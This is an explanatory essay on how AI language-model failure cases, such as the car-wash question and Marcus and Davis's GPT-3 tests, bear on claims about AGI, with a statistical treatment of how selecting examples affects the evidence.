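# Failure Cases and the "God of the Gaps" Argument in the Dispute over AI Capability

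## What the two sides are arguing about

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can solve difficult math problems and write working software. They also get some very easy questions wrong, and people disagree about what these errors show. Skeptics doubt that current AI systems have general intelligence, or that the current approach will produce it. Proponents think the systems already have it, or that the current approach is on course to produce it. Both sides use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean, roughly, a system with broad, human-like cognitive ability, but they disagree on the exact standard.

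Skeptics usually cite failure cases, which are specific inputs on which a system gives a wrong or absurd output. Proponents tend to reply that the skeptics cherry-picked the example or that the next model will fix it. The second reply reflects a wider charge that skeptics keep locating real intelligence in whatever machines cannot yet do, much as some Christians once located God in whatever science could not yet explain.

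A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust the parameters until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the user's question and often instructions from the company running the product. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more parameters, data and computation, without fundamentally new ideas, will keep removing the failures of AI systems.

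### A question about a car wash

By February 2026, a puzzle from a Mastodon user named Kevin had spread well beyond Mastodon. He asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash his car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, some of them about the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how a program could work out which unstated facts matter.

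Four chatbots on one afternoon are a small sample. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. On a single try, 42 chose "walk". He then asked each model ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 were right some of the time. The typical wrong answer explained that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers were reasoned no better. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes, then gave the same argument in all ten reruns but concluded "walk". Opper has a commercial interest, since the post recommends its tools for giving models better context, but Wunderlich published the data from every run.

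So the four chatbots Kevin picked were not unusual, but his question may have been. People rarely share the easy questions that models get right, so a famous failure doesn't show how often models succeed. Some researchers have tried to meet this objection by writing more questions of the same kind. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) adds a gas station and a tire shop to the car wash and words each scenario six ways; six of the seven models tested got 9 of 108 prompts right between them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger benchmark of 1,145 items, each of which describes something impossible but includes numbers that distract from it by suggesting a calculation. In one type of item, someone plans to carry water in a slotted spoon; in another, someone offers a photograph of banknotes as payment. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the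 time.

That makes it hard to dismiss the car wash example as a one-off. A proponent can still object that the 1,145 items were picked, because Wu and colleagues kept only items that a strong model had already failed. They acknowledge this and built the benchmark to expose weaknesses. It gives no estimate of how often such failures occur in everyday use.

Wunderlich's results mostly support the proponents' claim that the next model will fix the failure. Anthropic's Claude went from zero correct answers out of ten (Opus 4.5) to ten (Opus 4.6), Google's Gemini from four (2.5 Pro) to ten (3 Pro), and xAI's Grok from zero (Grok-3) to ten (Grok-4). But newer models did not reliably fix it, since OpenAI's score fell from seven with GPT-5 to zero with both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Settings may explain some of that drop, because Wunderlich used each provider's defaults, and the reasoning version of Grok-4.1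 scored eight while the non-reasoning version scored zero.

Skeptics also have a reply for cases where the fix is real. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguishes improvement on a specific example from failure on a general class of errors. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 got wrong. By December 2024 newer models could answer them. Marcus presumed this was because the questions were now in the training data, and he held that none of the underlying weaknesses in causal, physical or psychological reasoning had gone away. The car wash case follows a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on Kevin's question but avoided only 44.5% of the traps that Wu and colleagues set, though they chose the traps for being hard.

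### Three claims

Much of the quarrel over a case like this comes from people using it to support different conclusions. A failure to do some task X may serve as evidence for any of these:

- **(a)** This system cannot do X today.
- **(b)** This way of building AI will never do X.
- **(c)** This system is not AGI.

A failure is strong evidence for a claim when the failure would be surprising if the claim were false. GPT-5.2 got the car-wash question wrong ten times out of ten. Suppose that (a) is false of GPT-5.2, and that it can answer the question about as reliably as people do. Wunderlich had the firm Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". A model with that success rate would miss ten times in a row with probability 0.285¹⁰, or about 1 in 280,000. So the ten wrong answers are very good evidence for (a), at least for that prompt and those settings.

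The same ten answers are hardly evidence for or against (b), because a wrong answer from some model in early 2026 is to be expected, and about equally likely, whether or not large language models eventually master questions of this sort. For Kevin's exact question, (b) is already false, because Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 are all large language models and answered correctly every time.

A skeptic who wants to keep (b) has to restate it as a claim about a whole kind of problem and show that the failures persist as models improve. The evidence that they persist is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning avoided more traps. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by about ten percentage points, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by about four. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro (14.4%) did worse than its older R1 (23.8%). In *The Model Says Walk*, the preference for walking did not shrink steadily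 as models got larger.

Another weakness of claim (b) is that the phrase "this way of building AI" is ambiguous. Most people still call a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers a large language model, even though somebody had to invent that technique. Claim (b) is very hard to support if every successful addition counts as part of the current approach, and much easier if a skeptic can treat every addition as a new approach.

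Even (a) needs more care than it usually gets. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100, when given only a template for step-by-step reasoning. When the template was placed inside a longer prompt of the kind a commercial product uses, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one such prompt and 6 out of 20 with another. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test but favored the correct answer on 16 of 18 prompts in *The Model Says Walk*. Results like these support roughly the claim that a model does not answer correctly when asked in a particular way, which is weaker than the claim that it cannot. Wu and colleagues argue that the models they tested mostly have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it.

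Claim (c) depends on what AGI means. If a general intelligence must never miss a question this easy, the car wash question rules out most of the 53 models. It also rules out the 28.5% of Rapidata's respondents who chose "walk", though they had only two buttons and no further context, so the survey probably understates how well people do. If AGI means being able to do most office jobs, a trick question about a car wash is barely relevant. People have changed the standard repeatedly over the decades, which is a large part of what proponents complain about.

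### Where "God of the gaps" comes from

The complaint's name comes from a dispute among Christians. In his Lowell Lectures of 1893, the evangelist Henry Drummond criticized fellow believers who searched nature for things science had not explained, "gaps which they will fill up with God". He wanted them to see God in all of nature, including evolution. The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer made the same point from a Nazi prison in 1944, writing that if God is placed where knowledge stops, he is "continually in retreat" as knowledge advances. Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist, wrote in 1955 that such gaps "have the unpreventable habit of shrinking". Some writers credit Coulson with the phrase "God of the gaps", though Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, had used it in 1933.

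These men all believed in God. They accepted the argument's conclusion but thought the argument was bad and would embarrass the faith each time a scientist filled a gap. Critics of religion such as Richard Dawkins later used the same criticism for their own purposes.

In the AI version of the "God of the gaps" argument, intelligence takes the place of God, the gaps are the tasks that machines still fail, and each new model plays the part of advancing science. On this argument, skeptics who rest their case on the current list of failures will have to retreat every time the list gets shorter. A November 2025 Scientific American article makes the charge in its title, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article starts with a case in which the definition has commercial consequences. Under a revised agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an expert panel must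 verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, so the panel will have to decide what counts as AGI.

Whether or not the comparison is fair, it is aimed at people who infer (b) or (c) from the latest failures and have no other reason to believe them. It doesn't affect (a), because no later model can change the fact that GPT-5.2 failed the car-wash question. Drummond advised believers to find a better reason for their belief, and several skeptics would say they already had a better reason for theirs.

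### Who doubts what, and who claims what

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted opinion into two camps, "AI is real and dangerous" and "AI is fake and it sucks", with Marcus as the leading figure of the second. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, thought Newton was wrong about both the people and their views. Marcus also objected that a stupid system can be dangerous. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, instead divide the field by whether people think AGI will transform society. They describe the skeptics as more eclectic and find strong and weak versions of each side's position.

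Marcus expects AGI to come, but not soon. He wants hybrid systems in which a language model is one of several tools, alongside older methods that store and manipulate explicit symbols. His version of (b) is therefore only about scaling. His 2022 essay *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* calls the failures of large models "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. It also outlines his allies' concerns. Davis works on common sense, the everyday knowledge that the car-wash question requires. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses that a system must represent meaning in ways that go beyond anything GPT-3 was known to do.

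Yann LeCun, who helped to found modern neural-network research, believes in neural networks but doubts that bigger language models are enough to reach human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes a remark he made before he left Meta in 2025: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field is "back to the age of research again".

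The linguist Emily Bender has a more basic objection. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and generate text. She regards this grouping as marketing, going back to the grant proposal that introduced the term in the 1950s. If she is right, the question of whether a chatbot has reached AGI is confused, and no list of failures or successes could answer it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from autumn 2026, reports her complaint that news coverage either ignores critical voices or puts them in the "sceptics box".

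Proponents are no more uniform. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and co-authors Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence, which directly contradicts (c). Johnson reports for the University of California that they propose three tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle is gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

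Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, does not go that far. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He conceded that present systems are confused, tend to make things up, and are poor at acting on their own initiative, but he disputes how much follows from that. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, but denies that AGI must then be far away, because the timing depends on how much of a new approach the field needs. The last three landmarks on his list of discoveries date from 2017, 2022 and 2024.

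On (c), Alexander is closer to Marcus than to Chen and his co-authors, because neither he nor Marcus thinks AGI has arrived, and both expect that it will. Alexander and Marcus disagree about (b), which they had already argued about at length in 2022.

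## The 2022 exchange between Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander

The argument between Alexander and Marcus began with a post Alexander wrote about using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to design stained-glass windows. DALL-E often got his requests wrong, and he guessed that a slightly better model would fix most of these mistakes within months. A reader, Vitor, thought this was naive and offered a bet, which Alexander accepted. *My Bet*, which Alexander posted in June 2022, explains why he was confident, relying mostly on questions Marcus had used two years earlier to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's language models.

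Those models are long obsolete, and their scores don't indicate what current systems can do. But both sides still use nearly all of the arguments from the exchange.

### Two lists of failures

Marcus published the first list in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. A user typed the beginning of a passage and the model supplied a likely continuation. Nobody had given it a grammar or any facts about objects, space or time, so Marcus treated it as a test of John Locke's idea that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. Marcus holds the opposing view that intelligence needs some innate machinery.

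Marcus began with what GPT-2 did well. It wrote fluently, stayed on topic and coped with typos. When he typed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek", and it gave sensible languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai too. He then tried five smaller places, and it got one right. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", and it gave English for Hamburg. It also made arithmetic errors, giving five as the total of two trophies plus one more, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. Its answers also varied between tries. When a prompt described a man from Delphi, in Greece, it gave his likely language as Greek on one try, Latin on another and Coptic Arabic on a third.

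Marcus concluded that the experiment testing Locke's hypothesis had "so far" failed, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had said that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Someone who understands the trophy sentence works out what has happened on the table, whereas GPT-2 had only learned that a number should come next.

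OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. One prompt described a thirsty person with a bad cold who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Another prompt described clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, and GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

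Marcus and Davis thought a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit". They argued that GPT-3 learned which words go with which other words and inferred nothing about the world. In their view, GPT-3's story ended with the juice drinker's death because stories about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway often end that way.

The full record of their tests somewhat supports this. When they replaced the grape juice with bleach, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in the hospital, and they marked that a success. But with randomness turned off, it also hospitalized people for drinking suntan lotion and lubricant, and only the grape juice killed anyone. The ominous story probably led GPT-3 to write an ominous ending whatever was in the glass. If so, its right answer about bleach is no better evidence of understanding than its wrong answer about grape juice.

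OpenAI had not let Marcus and Davis use GPT-3, despite repeated requests, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 results, which Marcus and Davis graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings of the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the continuation it rates most probable. For two of the six failures in the article, GPT-3 had answered correctly at the other setting. In one of these, the problem was a dining table too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart at one setting and sawing the door in half at the other, and the article used the second answer.

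### Alexander tries the same questions

Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and the six from the GPT-3 article, all in Marcus's wording. He also tried a similar example for each prompt to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's questions by hand, and found no sign that it had.

Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures as fixed. The new model gave the correct totals of three trophies and four cookies, gave Greek as the language of the person from Mykonos, and answered that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would probably be fatal. It got two prompts wrong, and another two could be graded either way. In one of those two, it gave Spanish as the language of someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey. Alexander thought this was a better answer than Marcus's, which was English, because Americans don't tell each other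 that they speak fluent English, so a person from Trenton who mentions speaking a language fluently probably means a different one. When he rewrote the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered "English".

Alexander also got a correct answer to one of the failed questions by rewording it. In Marcus's version, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and the model continued that the keys were now "in my purse". When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar. An earlier retest on the forum LessWrong, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, had given GPT-3 even more help. The post introduced the questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly", and reported that GPT-3 handled every GPT-2 failure tried up to then.

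Marcus and Davis had anticipated the reply that rewording a prompt can fix a mistake. In 2020 they got the right answer about grape juice themselves by turning the story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair complaint about a product, but it weakens Alexander's argument less, because he only needed to show that some of the mistakes came from GPT-3 treating a logic puzzle as ordinary prose.

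Alexander scored the newer model at 4.5 on the six GPT-3 failures. Within a day or so, Davis and Marcus had run 80 of their old examples, including those six, through the public version and graded them more severely in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

| Prompt | GPT-3 in the 2020 article | Alexander, June 2022 | Davis and Marcus, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Right | Flawed |
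| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Right | Right |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | A bailiff shows the lawyer into court | Half right | Wrong |
| Present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | Right | Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Drifts into the history of a cremation business | Right | Right |

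Some of the gap comes from chance, since the model gave different answers about the juice, and some comes from differences in grading. The two bathing-suit answers were nearly the same, each calling the suit inappropriate and then offering excuses for wearing it. Alexander gave half a mark, and Davis and Marcus gave none, partly because the answer they graded added that a court might relax its rules in hot weather.

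Davis and Marcus counted 40 successes across all 80 examples, or 50%, up from 45% in 2020, and called this "only a slight improvement". They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have noticed any answers getting worse.

Their own comparison also has a problem. The 45% combines two temperature settings at which GPT-3 had performed very differently. The published list has 48 successes in 82 tests at zero, and 23 in 75 at the more random setting of 0.7. The 2022 rerun used only 0.7. At that setting, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%, which is hard to call slight, although the two sets of prompts don't match exactly and other settings may have differed. In 2020 Marcus and Davis had called their totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to measure progress with them, but they did so themselves in this comparison.

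### The hype cycle, and what ELIZA does to it

Alexander saw these two rounds as instances of a pattern, which he called the AI hype cycle:

1. Somebody releases a new AI and shows it doing amazing things.
2. Somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks, and argues that those tasks need true intelligence while the AI only matches patterns.
3. Months or years later, somebody builds a bigger pattern-matcher that does the tasks.
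4. The objectors find slightly less trivial tasks that the bigger model fails, and argue that these are the ones that need true intelligence.
5. Everyone starts again.

Alexander allowed that humans may have a kind of intelligence that GPT models lack and that no descendant of GPT will ever have, and he didn't claim to have refuted Marcus. He complained that none of Marcus's examples bears on this question, since the next model gets each of them right within a year or two.

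Alexander used ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot therapist that worked almost entirely by matching keywords, to explain how Marcus could still be right. ELIZA did not track where it was in a conversation. If a user said "Hello" an hour in, it said "Hello" back and tried to start over. Alexander imagined an ELIZA 2.0 that would ask about the odd greeting instead. A critic who had complained about the original response would lose that example but still be right that the program has nothing like human intelligence.

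This concession helps Marcus less than it seems to. People can be confident about ELIZA because they can read its rules and see that it matches keywords, so the silly greeting only illustrates what they already know. Marcus had made a similar comparison in 2020, when he wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA and merely had a larger database. But nobody could read GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters the way a programmer reads ELIZA's rules. Marcus had to infer how GPT-2 worked from how OpenAI had trained it and from the mistakes it made, so he loses some of his evidence if those mistakes disappear.

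Alexander admitted that his own case was thin. He called himself "a dumb pattern-matcher" who could only take a few past experiences and hope that the future would resemble them. He felt that a new Marcus post listing things an AI couldn't do was a sign that an AI would soon do them.

### Six classes of problem

The next day, Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted a good deal of this. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, several of his examples no longer worked, and the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up. He thought none of this touched his claim, which was about kinds of problem and not particular strings of words. He listed six:

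- biological reasoning
- physical reasoning
- social reasoning
- practical reasoning
- keeping track of objects and individuals
- non sequiturs, where the text wanders off into something irrelevant

Marcus asked whether anyone would seriously claim that GPT-3 or any of its successors had solved one of these problems. He saw "zero qualitative change" because, in his view, the systems still had no internal model of the world and simply drew on more text.

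He also denied moving the goalposts. He and Davis had set them out in their book *Rebooting AI*, which went to press in 2019 before either had heard of GPT-2. The record mostly supports him. Marcus had already asked GPT-2 the dry-cleaner question. The story about Jack's top comes from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, so nobody can have devised it to make GPT-3 fail. Step 4 of Alexander's cycle, in which objectors retreat to slightly harder tasks, therefore describes these two lists poorly. The GPT-3 prompts are longer and more elaborate than "I have four plates", but they test the same everyday knowledge.

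Marcus also cited limited access in his defense. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had promised in 2020 to invite him and Davis to use GPT-3 but never did, so they had to wait until the company opened it to everyone in November 2021. Before that they had roughly 150 examples, thanks to Summers-Stay. For DALL-E 2 they had 14, because they didn't want to impose on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had shared his access. Marcus compared the work to playing twenty questions. It could give them a good hunch about where a model was weak, but he didn't expect every example to hold up, especially when the same prompt could produce different answers.

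That's a reasonable excuse for examples that later fail to replicate. It also means that the six classes were based on a hunch, and Marcus never said what success rate would count as solving one. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions about physical objects right, but a determined critic can still find a failure in an afternoon. Alexander would consider the problem nearly solved, while Marcus might say it hasn't changed at all. Marcus offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to, though he disagreed with Marcus about what those failures would mean.

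Davis found a new example of an old class of failure. Researchers had recently found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 much better at some standard problems. Davis tried this with the question: "Sally's cow died yesterday. When will the cow be alive again?" GPT-3 allowed a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new one to be born, and gave nine months as the earliest date. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) collects variations on the question. In one, GPT-3 proposed reviving the cow with CPR and a defibrillator. But when Davis asked whether a cow named Bess would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered that she never would. It said that a dead cow stays dead when asked whether the cow would live again, but not when the wording presupposed that it would. Davis described the collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", but said it included most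 of what he had tried.

### A five-year-old takes the test

Alexander's second post challenged Marcus's argument that GPT-3 has no model of the world. As Alexander read it, the argument was that anything with such a model would never make such ridiculous mistakes. He replied that people make ridiculous mistakes all the time. He put Marcus's questions to "the local five-year-old", who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model.

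Alexander had 15 prompts, and those percentages fit 11 correct answers for the child and 9.5 for GPT-3. The GPT-3 score combines his stricter count of five on the first list with 4.5 on the second. With his more generous count of seven on the first list, GPT-3 would have scored 11.5 and beaten the child. The result therefore depends on how Alexander judged the answers about Trenton and about an anvil that makes a foot bleed.

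Even with perfect grading, one child's answers can't show how five-year-olds in general compare with GPT-3. She may also have missed some questions because she had never heard of hydrochloric acid or didn't know what lawyers wear to court, rather than because she couldn't reason. GPT-3's training data covered both. Marcus's argument was about the kind of mistakes GPT-3 made, and two test-takers can get the same score while making different kinds of mistakes.

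Still, Alexander didn't need an average. One person who makes mistakes like these is enough to refute the claim that no one with a world model makes them. The child is such a counterexample if her errors resembled GPT-3's, but a score alone doesn't show whether they did. Alexander also supported his point with an interview by the psychologist Alexander Luria, who told a peasant in Uzbekistan that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what color the bears there are. The man replied that he had only seen black bears and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. Alexander took this to mean that people build formal reasoning, with effort and schooling, out of something more like pattern-matching.

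Marcus dismissed the Luria material as an attack on a straw man. He wrote that humans are bad at arithmetic, but that nobody can claim to have built an AGI just because their machine makes arithmetic errors too. Marcus was right about this, but Alexander hadn't claimed otherwise. Alexander was arguing that errors don't prove the absence of a world model, which is compatible with wanting a machine to make fewer of them.

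Alexander also pointed out that GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. He gave a rough estimate, which he called irresponsible, that a human brain has the equivalent of a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3. He saw no way for Marcus to know that the improvement would stop before models reached that size. But he didn't claim to know that it would continue, and put his confidence in his own account at close to 50-50.

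By the end, Marcus and Alexander were closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander attached probabilities to several predictions, some with dates, and Marcus named a feat that would make him admit he was wrong. Alexander's figures implied a 60% chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift, and Marcus put the chance at 90%. They were further apart on whether the solution would involve the explicit symbols that Marcus favors. Marcus gave that an 80% chance and estimated Alexander's probability at 34%.

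### GPT-4 and the problem of famous questions

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, one of Alexander's readers asked it for short answers and then gave it the 15 prompts from his post. The reader reported that GPT-4 got all 15 right, including the one about Jack's top, for which Alexander had marked an earlier model's answer wrong in 2022.

Commenters immediately objected that the test was no longer fair. Marcus's questions had been on the internet for about three years and were almost certainly in the training data. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had put them there on purpose. The reader had tried rewording a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorization. Another commenter doubted that exposure would have helped, because the posts recorded GPT-3's wrong answers rather than correct ones. But Marcus and Davis had explained in print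 how to get a wide table through a doorway, and Alexander had published a page of correct completions with check marks beside them.

It was reasonable to worry about contamination in GPT-4's case, meaning that its training data might have included test questions or their answers. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, from HiTZ, a language-technology center in the Basque Country, describes a check that the programmer Horace He made in the week of GPT-4's release. On easy problems from a coding-contest site, GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so outsiders couldn't explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures. An article in Communications of the ACM raised the same difficulty about a study that gave GPT-3 well-known problems from psychology. A clean test would require retraining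 the model on text with every reference to those problems removed, and according to the article, that was unlikely to happen.

The reader who ran the GPT-4 test proposed an easier way forward, challenging Marcus to write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish and mostly do the same to GPT-5. A commenter generalized the challenge, arguing that if some class of problem really does stay hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which they keep doing badly for years. Wu and colleagues' 2026 collection of impossible situations is a candidate, but it's too new to tell whether it will stay hard.

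## How failures and successes are selected

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what GPT-4's failures would mean, but both assumed that anyone who looked for them would find some. A mistake found by searching can refute the claim that a model never makes mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the model makes them, which is usually what people are arguing about.

### When one example is enough

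A single exception is enough to disprove some claims, no matter how it was found. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, discuss a customer-service chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a bereavement discount the airline didn't offer. A Canadian court held Air Canada liable. The chatbot's success rate with other customers didn't change what it had promised this passenger.

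Proponents can use the same logic. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes it as a famous problem that had been the subject of numerous papers. This result refuted the claim that AI would never settle an open problem mathematicians care about, regardless of how many other problems the same system had failed to solve.

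A selected example cannot by itself show how often a system succeeds or fails. "GPT-3 has a poor grasp of reality" and "AI can now do research mathematics" are both claims about what a system usually does. To support either claim, people have to report how many prompts or problems they tried.

### The chance of finding a failure

Suppose a system gets a share p of prompts of some kind wrong, and someone tries n prompts of that kind, picked at random. The chance that the system gets every one right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

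| Failure rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 150 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A system that is right 98% of the time will more likely than not fail at least once in 35 tries. Those tries can also be spread across many people. If a million people each ask a question that the system gets wrong once in 100,000 times, about ten of them will see a failure, and everyone else may hear only from those ten.

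The formula also applies to successes, with p as the success rate. A system that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50, and its developer can then show that solution.

Real searchers often do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from each answer what makes the system fail. Wu and colleagues automated this for the impossible situations in their benchmark. A strong model tried to answer each candidate question, and another model judged the answer. If the first model fell for the trap and the question sounded natural, the question remained a candidate. If the first model spotted the trap, a third model rewrote the question to hide it better. Wu and colleagues then kept the five top versions of each scenario, ranked by a score that favored worse failures.

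This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes even the ranking of models a little uncertain, because questions tuned against one model may target its weaknesses more than those of other models.

### How selection changes the evidence

Suppose that a system without some ability fails 50% of the prompts that call for it, while a system with the ability fails 2% of them through occasional slips. Someone picks one such prompt at random, runs it once, and the system fails. This failure is 25 times as likely if the system lacks the ability as if it has it. By Bayes' theorem, a reader should multiply their earlier odds that the system lacks the ability by this number, the likelihood ratio. A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the odds at 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

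Now suppose the reader hears only that somebody found a failure in 150 tries. A system without the ability would almost certainly produce one, but a system with the ability would also do so 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05, which raises a reader's confidence that the system lacks the ability from 50% to only 51%. The failed prompt and the absurd answer may be identical in both cases.

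The result becomes informative again if the searcher also reports how many of the 150 tries failed. A system without the ability should fail about 75 times and one with it about 3 times, so most counts leave little doubt. The dividing line is at 26 failures, which very slightly favors the view that the system lacks the ability. A count of 25 favors the view that it has the ability by 38 to 1.

These numbers hold only if the prompts are a random sample. If the searcher chose prompts that looked likely to cause trouble, an able system might fail far more than 2% of them, and a reader who applied the calculation anyway would underestimate the system. So anyone reporting the count needs to explain how the searcher chose the prompts.

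Marcus and Davis supplied both for GPT-3 when they published their full set of roughly 150 examples alongside the six failures in their article.

They also explained why their totals, 70 failures in 157 tests, were "essentially meaningless" and should not be treated as a failure rate. They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it. The 80 or so examples they kept might be most of what they tried or a tenth of it.

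Davis was similarly candid about his later experiments with the dead cow and other stories. He had left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 answered correctly. He had also left out some tests with Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, because he was confident GPT-3 would do well on them.

This openness lets a proponent fairly reply that GPT-3 passed 45% of the tests that remained after its critics had removed many of the easy ones, though the examples are still not a random sample.

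### Retesting only the failures

Selection can also distort a comparison between two models. Marcus quoted Davis's objection that Alexander's retest of old failures "couldn't detect backsliding", meaning cases where a newer model gets something wrong that an older one got right. Such a retest can make the newer model look better even if it is no better overall.

Take two equally good models. Each answers 60% of prompts correctly, and whether one gets a prompt right has nothing to do with whether the other does. On 100 prompts, the expected results are:

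| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Someone who reran the old model's 40 failures on the new model would see 24 correct answers and naturally say that the new model had fixed 60% of the problems. But 24 prompts that the old model handled correctly now fail, and nobody reruns those. A skeptic who retested only the old successes could likewise announce that the new model had broken 40% of them.

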